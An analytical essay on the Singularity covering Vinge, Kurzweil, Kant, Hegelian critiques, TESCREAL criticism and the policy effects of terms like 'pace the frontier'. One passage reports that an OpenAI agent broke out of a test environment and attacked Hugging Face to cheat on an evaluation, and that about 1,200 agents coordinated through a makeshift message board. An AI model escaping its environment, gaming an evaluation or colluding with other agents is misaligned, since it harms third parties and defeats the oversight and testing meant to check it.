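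The resemblance to religion would reduce a 10% chance to 1% only if it were eleven times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true. So large a ratio is hard to believe for the feedback loop, since most of the resemblance is to promises of immortality and a transformed universe. Someone who started at 10% because grand predictions usually fail has also already taken part of this evidence into account, and should lower the figure by less.

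## Is the Singularity an idea that lies beyond possible knowledge?

Kurzweil thinks people can say a good deal about life after the Singularity. Vinge thought they could say very little, because he expected it to be a point where "our models must be discarded". Even if Vinge was right, the Singularity may not be a transcendental idea, which for Kant was roughly an idea that lies beyond knowledge. Kant was concerned with things that nobody could experience at all, and people can live through an event they failed to predict.

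### Vinge's wall across the future

Vinge's main reason was an analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt to new problems at the speed of natural selection. Humans can imagine the results of trying something, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds that could do this much faster still would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals. He wrote that he could offer only analogies for what would happen a month or two after such minds appeared.

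He also drew on the experience of science fiction writers. When they tried to extrapolate technology carefully, they felt "an opaque wall across the future", and the wall was getting closer. This is weak evidence about what people can know, because novelists, unlike forecasters, need characters whom readers can follow.

Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence imagined a human-level mind running very fast, which he called weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would mean thinking better as well as faster. He asked whether a dog's mind, sped up to live through a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. If it wouldn't, it is a mistake to picture a superintelligence as a very fast human.

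Vinge's most radical suggestion was that our concepts might fail along with our forecasts. Strongly superhuman minds might copy and merge parts of themselves, or grow and shrink to suit a problem. He thought our ideas of good and evil might not fit such a world, because they assume separate, unchanging minds that communicate slowly.

Vinge still made guesses about the world after the Singularity. For example, he thought a mind that lived for ever would have to keep growing, or after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop. He also said that if no Singularity was coming, people would see computer hardware stop improving in the early 2000s, because engineers couldn't automate its increasingly complex design. So in Vinge's view, people can't know what happens after superhuman minds arrive, but they can check whether that arrival is getting closer.

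Vinge later softened the claim. In *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), he says only that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He also ranked several scenarios, though he joked that he had no business speculating. He thought the second most likely was that no Singularity would happen because people would never learn to manage complex software. Robin Hanson, who had tried to focus the discussion on Vinge's concept, gave up and concluded that it just meant "big changes will come when we get superhumans." Hanson's conclusion was reasonable, since "less understandable" is a matter of degree and Vinge didn't say how much less.

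### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Suppose a chess novice watches the former world champion Garry Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster. The novice can't guess either player's next move. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that the novice's belief that Kasparov is the better player is a prediction about the result. The game could end in a vast number of positions, and the novice expects one in which Kasparov has won. A draw or a loss would count against the belief.

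Yudkowsky can also predict that a friend will get him to the airport in an unfamiliar city, without knowing any of the turns in advance. One reader of his post compares this to setting a thermostat to 20°C. We know roughly how warm the room will be tomorrow, but not when the heating will come on.

These predictions depend on knowing the goal. Kasparov wants to win, and the friend wants Yudkowsky to catch his flight. If we don't know what a superhuman machine is trying to do, we can infer from its skill only that it will probably succeed.

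They also depend on limits to what the machine can do. In Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that the program won't reach out and knock over the board. It is much harder to list what a superhuman machine could do in the wider world.

We might still be able to know something about posthuman minds. People sometimes say that we could understand them no better than insects understand us. Hal Finney, who took part in the 1998 discussion, replied that insects cope with us fairly well. A butterfly knows nothing about human society, but it avoids large animals, which helps it escape people trying to catch it. People might likewise get a few simple things right about minds far beyond their own. However, butterflies evolved their caution over many generations of living among large animals, and we have no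 such history with superhuman minds.

Another participant, Damien Sullivan, pointed out that companies already make things too complicated for any one person to grasp, such as a Boeing 747. Its passengers can still predict where it will land.

### An event that nobody could foresee

Some philosophers would make unpredictability part of the Singularity's definition. In *Transhumanism*, a doctoral dissertation at York University in Toronto, Sherbert (2024) treats the Singularity as an "event" in Jacques Derrida's sense, meaning something unforeseeable, unique and always partly unknowable. Sherbert also draws on Martin Heidegger, who wrote of an event that withdraws from every attempt to calculate it. He says his subject is the ethics and religious structure of transhumanism, not the feasibility of its predictions.

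He accuses Kurzweil of contradicting himself. Kurzweil compares the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which no outside observer can see past. Yet he gives a date for the Singularity and says that looking beyond it is "difficult, although not impossible".

Comparing the Singularity to a black hole does not rule out predicting when it will happen. Physicists can work out where a black hole's horizon lies without seeing inside, and a forecaster could date the Singularity without knowing what comes next. Kurzweil's descriptions of life afterwards are harder to reconcile with the comparison, but he says that people lack understanding only for now and will gain it by merging with their machines.

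Derrida's definition also covers far more than the Singularity. Sherbert's own example is the sinking of the *Titanic* in 1912, which no retelling can make present again. Historians still know when the ship sank and what it hit. If the Singularity is unknowable only in the way the sinking is, people could know a great deal about it.

Sherbert's other, more serious charge is that Kurzweil's forecasts help to produce the future they seem merely to describe, and that calling this future inevitable denies people a choice about it. Whether forecasts have this effect is an ordinary question about causes. Researchers could ask, for instance, whether companies spend more on automating AI research because they expect an intelligence explosion.

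### Kant's three ideas

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant asked what reason can know without experience. He used "transcendental" for inquiry into what makes knowledge possible, and "transcendent" for principles that require us to go beyond all possible experience. People often confuse the two words. When Vinge wrote of "transcendental events", he seems to have meant overwhelming ones. People would live through those events or die in them, so even if the events were baffling, they would not be beyond possible experience.

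A transcendental idea begins with an ordinary habit of reasoning. Why is Xanthippe mortal? Because she is human, and all humans are mortal. Why are humans mortal? Because they are animals, and all animals are mortal. Kraus, in *Kant’s Ideas of Reason*, uses this example to show how each answer gives a more general condition and invites another question. Reason wants the series to be complete, so it forms the concept of all the conditions taken together, with nothing left to explain. Kant thought this produced three main ideas:

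- *The soul* is the single subject to which all of a person's thoughts belong.
- *The world-whole* is the complete series of everything that appears in space and time.
- *God* is the being on which everything else depends.

No one could experience any of these. A person can notice one thought after another, but never observes a separate thing that has them all. An astronomer can look further and further into space without ever seeing all of it.

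Kant thought people go wrong by turning good advice into a statement of fact. It is good advice to keep looking for further conditions, but it doesn't follow that the complete series of conditions exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Critique of Metaphysics* explains that people then "hypostatize" the idea, meaning they treat it as an object existing outside the mind and try to learn facts about it. Kant believed that this illusion never goes away. He compared it to the moon, which looks larger when it rises even to an astronomer who knows that it isn't.

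The ideas still have a legitimate use as guides to inquiry, which Kant called their regulative use. A scientist who thinks of nature as one system will keep looking for laws that connect separate findings, although no finding could prove that the whole of nature is connected. Kraus compares some of Kant's lesser ideas, such as pure water and pure air, to scientists' idealised models.

Scholars disagree about whether Kant's three main ideas are useful fictions or refer to real things that we can't know. Kant didn't claim to have proved that there is no soul or God. So if the Singularity were a transcendental idea, nobody could know that it will happen, but it could still happen.

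### An endless series treated as finished

Good's series of ever better machines can lead to an idea that lies beyond possible knowledge. Engineers can take this idea as advice to keep looking for the next improvement. But someone who concludes that the series ends in a machine of unlimited intelligence treats an endless series as finished.

No experience could confirm that such a machine existed. Testers can set only a finite number of problems, and a machine that solved them all might fail the next one. An equation in which intelligence becomes infinite on a certain date doesn't make confirmation possible, because every measurement would still give a finite number. Ord similarly found from the mathematics that no measurements over a limited range can settle whether growth is singular.

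The comparison with Kant is inexact because his series run backwards, from a thing to whatever it depends on, whereas self-improvement runs forwards. Kant thought that people feel compelled by reason to complete only the backward kind. He called the idea of the whole series of future changes in the world an arbitrary invention that reasoning does not require. By his standards, the idea of a completed ascent to unlimited intelligence is harder to justify than the idea of the soul, because researchers can drop it.

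Kurzweil sometimes comes close to what Kant considered a legitimate use of such an idea. Sherbert quotes a passage in which Kurzweil writes that evolution moves towards God, "although never quite reaching this ideal". Kant allowed ideals that people approach and never reach, but only as guides for their own inquiries. Kurzweil presents his ideal as a fact about where the universe is going, which Kant warned against.

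A claim about research productivity, by contrast, can be tested. Suppose a researcher predicts that, with the number of chips fixed, each of the next five doublings in software quality will take less time than the one before, because AI will be doing more of the research. This prediction includes a cause, a range and something to measure, and it is false if any of the five doublings is not faster than the one before.

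In Kant's terms it is a hypothesis, which goes beyond what anyone has observed but stays within possible experience. Kraus gives "all animals are mortal" as an example, but notes that nobody could watch an animal for the infinite time needed to establish that it was immortal. An unlimited intelligence would present the same difficulty, but five doublings would not, and neither would an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it.

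### Is "general intelligence" one thing?

Even a modest forecast can reintroduce the transcendental idea by using the word "intelligence". If general intelligence means ability at every possible task, it is the concept of a completed whole, and any test covers only part of that whole.

Descartes reasoned from "I think" to the existence of a thing that thinks, the soul. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant objected that this turns a formal feature of how we think about ourselves into a claim about an object. Someone could make a similar mistake by combining a machine's scores on 20 tests into one number, then assuming that the number measures a single thing inside the machine that will improve its performance on every other task.

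Vinge's thought experiment about a dog's mind run at high speed is a reason to doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, because the dog thinks faster without gaining insight. The recent acceleration in AI is another, since Epoch AI found it concentrated in programming and mathematics.

A single number can still be informative. Temperature summarises the motion of many molecules, and it reliably predicts which way heat will flow. An index of AI capability deserves similar trust if it predicts results on tests that its makers didn't use to build it. Forecasters interested in the speed of AI research can also avoid the problem by measuring the research directly, for example by tracking gains in algorithmic efficiency.

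### A confusion of reason?

The Singularity might instead rest on a mistake about what minds are. Frisch's (2022) bachelor's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, *Hegel and AGI*, asks whether it is the result of a technical condition or a "confusion of reason". The thesis starts from the philosopher Nick Land, who expects superintelligence to leave people unable to make sense of their world. Systems that even their programmers don't fully understand would increasingly run society. For Frisch, this would end the human subject as Kant described it, a mind that organises its experience into an intelligible world.

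The philosopher Yuk Hui thinks the danger comes from technology becoming a single global system that takes in data, revises itself much as an organism does, and develops its own way of knowing. Frisch gives the example of Netflix, whose algorithms choose films for people and so take over a little of their thinking. Hui wants to break up this system by developing different kinds of technology based on how different cultures understand the world.

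Reza Negarestani, another philosopher, thinks people misunderstand how humans relate to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. They expect AGI to replace humanity because they treat "human" and "AGI" as fixed and opposite kinds. Drawing on Hegel, he defines mind by its activity of reflecting on itself as members of a community give and ask for reasons. A machine that took part would continue this activity, so he denies that it would replace humanity.

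Frisch sides with Negarestani and considers the objection that this approach only rearranges concepts and solves nothing in reality. He replies that Negarestani also accepts the need for physical changes, but wants people to examine their concepts before deciding which changes to make.

People could clear up the confusion Negarestani describes by revising two concepts, whereas Kant's illusion comes from reason itself and persists after someone has exposed it. Revising the concepts also wouldn't affect how fast AI improves. Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster have the same kind of mind and belong to the same community of players, yet Kasparov usually wins. A machine could likewise continue the human project exactly as Negarestani hopes and still do ten years of human research in one year.

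## How does the choice of words change the debate?

The words used to describe an intelligence explosion can speed up or slow down AI research only by changing what people do. Sherbert alleged that Kurzweil's forecasts had this effect. Wording can also make it unclear what a speaker has claimed, so that people who accept a measurement feel they have also accepted a hope.

Four descriptions of roughly the same hypothesis differ widely in tone. Kurzweil writes of humans transcending biology. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised a mild version in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. Chan and colleagues write that an acceleration "could" happen. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect a growing society of people and machines instead of a single supreme mind. All four combine forecasts and values with claims that researchers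 can test now.

| Speaker | Testable now | Forecast | Hope or value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper | The Singularity comes in about 2045 | Evolution gives life its purpose |
| Altman | Some scientists get two or three times as much done with AI | Robots may do real-world tasks in 2027 | Superintelligence should be cheap and widely available |
| Chan and colleagues | AI did 26% of Anthropic's research work with only high-level supervision in August 2026 | AI may be able to do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028 | Governments should prepare before an explosion starts |
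| Evans and colleagues | Some AI models reason better when they debate with themselves | Billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents will produce the next explosion together | No concentration of intelligence should regulate itself |

### What people come to expect

"Transcending biology" suggests an escape from the body, and Kurzweil supports this idea with data on the falling price of computing. But cheaper computing doesn't show that people will live as long as they want.

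Altman uses equally dramatic terms but tells readers to expect little drama. He wrote that "the takeoff has started", but also that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* points out that his essay's title alone suggests a big but manageable change. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Altman of trying to convince people that everything will be fine when the default is that it won't be. Altman does say that developers must first solve alignment, which means getting AI to pursue what people really want over the long term, but he gives no reason to think they will solve it in time.

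Altman also describes progress as one smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential curve looks that way from every point, so the description can't show that 2025 was special or that anyone had passed an "event horizon". If AI let researchers do a decade's work in a year, as he thinks it might, progress would no longer follow the same curve.

His dated forecasts are more useful. He expected AI to find new insights in 2026, and OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem that September clearly fulfilled that forecast.

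Altman's claim about the Singularity is harder to check. In July 2026 he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, notes that if the change is gradual, people can treat each new AI ability as another sign that the Singularity has arrived. The week before Altman's remark, an OpenAI agent had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Elon Musk replied to a post that mentioned the attack, writing that "we are in the Singularity." Brian Jackson, an analyst, disagreed because the AI hadn't set its own goals and OpenAI could still shut it down. Neither Altman nor Musk had named a result that would show they were wrong.

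Chan and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments and supply chains take time. Jack Clark, a co-author and Anthropic co-founder, used stronger language in his newsletter. He said in *Import AI 458* that AI might soon be able to develop its own successor, and that the resulting process would "utterly transform the economy and the broader world" (Clark, 2026).

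Careful wording can disappear when other people repeat it. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) reported that, according to Chan and his co-authors, self-improving models "will create" an explosion. Olson explains further down that they consider this far from certain. On the same day, Stan (2026) kept the original "could" in *The window for action may close*.

A definition can also change what researchers find when they ask for opinions. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as growth in AI capabilities "beyond our comprehension". Someone who expected ten years of progress in one year, but thought people could still understand it, would have to say they didn't expect an explosion, although Chan and his co-authors would say they did.

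### A society instead of a single mind

Evans and colleagues think the usual picture of one enormous mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong. In earlier experiments, they found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate between different points of view. Encouraging this debate made the models more accurate on hard problems. This debate also increased when training rewarded models only for correct answers.

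Evans and his co-authors see the same pattern in history. Language, writing and bureaucracy made groups more intelligent without improving anyone's brain. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't need to understand the economy that the accounts helped to run. They call each of these changes an "intelligence explosion" and say the next one has already begun. This is another meaning of the term, and it doesn't require AI to make years of progress within months.

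The experiments support the idea that debate improves reasoning, but they don't show that many minds will improve AI faster than one, or how quickly AI will improve. The proposed contrast between one mind and many is also weaker than it looks, because Chan and colleagues expect millions of AI researchers to work in parallel. Trammell's question about how many can usefully work in parallel applies to a society of agents too.

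Evans and colleagues worry that picturing advanced AI as a single mind leads governments to try to prevent a technology that may never exist. They would rather build institutions in which people and AI agents check each other. A court works because the roles of judge, lawyer and jury have clear rules, whoever fills them. Similarly, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for bias.

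The Hugging Face attack is a good reason to take groups of agents seriously, but it isn't reassuring. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents separate tasks, and that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board. Rules for groups of agents would help here, but so would limits on how fast companies develop more capable agents.

### Does talk of destiny serve companies?

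In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres asked why companies want to build AGI. They traced the goal to seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They named the group TESCREAL, after the movements' initials. Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, cosmists want to spread through space and re-engineer the universe, and longtermists give great weight to people who will live in the distant future.

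In the Truthdig conversation *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said that people who want to accelerate AI and people who fear it often share the same vision of immortality and space colonies. They differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) describes how Gebru and Torres think this language helps companies. Describing AI as if it were a person helps a company avoid responsibility for what it does to workers and users. Describing AGI as a threat to humanity lets the company call itself a safety organisation while it sells unsafe products and gains power. Meanwhile, environmental damage and harm to marginalised groups get less attention.

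Gebru and Torres also trace the pursuit of AGI through transhumanism to twentieth-century eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, says that racist, sexist and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. If so, that is a good reason to ask who would benefit from the technology, but it has no bearing on how fast AI can improve AI.

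Their engineering argument doesn't depend on this history. According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, engineers can evaluate a system built for a particular purpose, but nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. This is a strong objection to any promise that AGI will be safe for every use. But researchers can still test particular abilities, including the ability to do AI research.

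The science writer Adam Becker makes a related criticism in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes an "ideology of technological salvation" in which people only have to align AI, and technology then solves everything else. The NZ Herald quotes his warning that anyone who claims to know "the one inevitable future" deserves deep scepticism. He argues that talk of destiny hides the many political choices people face.

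Becker's technical case has held up less well. In a review of *More Everything Forever*, Grossman (2025) reports that Becker expected exponential trends in computing to end and thought AGI was at best a long way off. Exponential trends do end, but AI could improve a lot before they do, and a software intelligence explosion wouldn't need better chips. AI has also taken over much of the work of AI research since the book came out. Becker's objection to inevitability still applies even if AGI arrives soon.

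Some replies defend the people being criticized. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* objects that the TESCREAL label reduces a diverse set of ideas to a stereotype and blames everyone for the worst believers. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, largely agrees with Becker but doubts that most people in these movements are unusually hypocritical. He adds that the first breakthroughs might never have happened without their extraordinary hopes.

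A warning can also be both profitable and true. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objected to letting the industry regulate itself. That objection is sensible even if the warning is entirely correct.

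The claim that such warnings distract people from present harms needs more evidence. Gebru and Torres studied leaders' writings, investigative reporting and the history of the movements. Those sources can show what people believed and whom they funded, but not how the public would have reacted to plainer language. Researchers could test this by giving randomly chosen readers different descriptions of the same company, then asking them to divide a regulator's budget between present and future harms.

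### From descriptions to rules

A government can't require a company to report how close humanity is to transcending biology, but it can ask how much of the company's research AI does. Chan and colleagues want governments to act on three priorities:

- *Visibility.* Companies would report how much research AI does, how fast their software improves and how they divide research spending. Independent auditors could work inside the companies, much as nuclear inspectors work inside power stations.
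- *Steering.* Governments could require safety measures before development continues, limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period, or prepare ways to pause particular research work in data centres. They would also need ways to verify that other countries were keeping to any agreement.
- *Adaptation.* Governments would write emergency plans and strengthen defences in advance. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture and deliver vaccines.

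They warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except a favourite.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow down so that safety work can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster, because the risks depend on what people choose to do. It proposed a law requiring companies to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposed wait is 60 to 90 days, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

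In Ord's terms, the law would set a minimum generation time. Companies could use a much stronger model in this way at most about 26 times a year with the 14-day wait, six times with a 60-day wait, and four times with a 90-day wait. Even a minimum that covered every improvement would rule out only singular growth. An intelligence explosion would still be possible, because each new model could be a very large advance. Companies might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, so the law's effect depends heavily on how it defines "much stronger".

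People who believe an outcome is inevitable seem more likely to resign themselves to it or rush toward it. If nobody can stop a superintelligence, rules look pointless, and the remaining question is who builds it first. Some evidence suggests that such a belief has affected policy. Farrell writes, based on off-the-record conversations, that prominent people in the Biden administration expected something like Vinge's Singularity soon. He says this expectation was the main reason the United States denied China its most advanced AI chips.

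Even if he is right, the officials may have responded to the idea of a feedback loop rather than to the grand language. A careful estimate of r could have had the same effect. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke rivals to act first, so describing the process in measurable terms doesn't remove the temptation to hurry.

Showing that politicians repeat phrases is easier than showing that the phrases change their decisions. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) records that a speech to the European Parliament echoed a campaign group's warning about the "risk of extinction from AI". In a September 2026 letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), legislators asked AI companies to "pace the frontier" under an agreement that outsiders could verify, but they might have asked for the same agreement without using that phrase.

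### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On September 29, 2026, President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the US government's preferred term for all AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). He also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

For researchers, superintelligence is still hypothetical, but under the order, even an agency's spam filter counts as Super Intelligence. An official could truthfully say that Super Intelligence already exists and is mostly harmless, while a researcher warns that superintelligence might escape human control. A law that restricted "superintelligence" without defining it could cover every spam filter or no existing system.

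Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies still use "AI", while the White House has used the new term in several initiatives, including a competition for children. Trump calls the new term more accurate because the technology is "not artificial, it's super", though he added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that people need to be careful.

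The idea that the name makes the public less willing to restrain AI is still a guess. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the order as an effort to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein in its development. The order may not achieve that purpose, since a grander name could make people either prouder of AI or more afraid of it.
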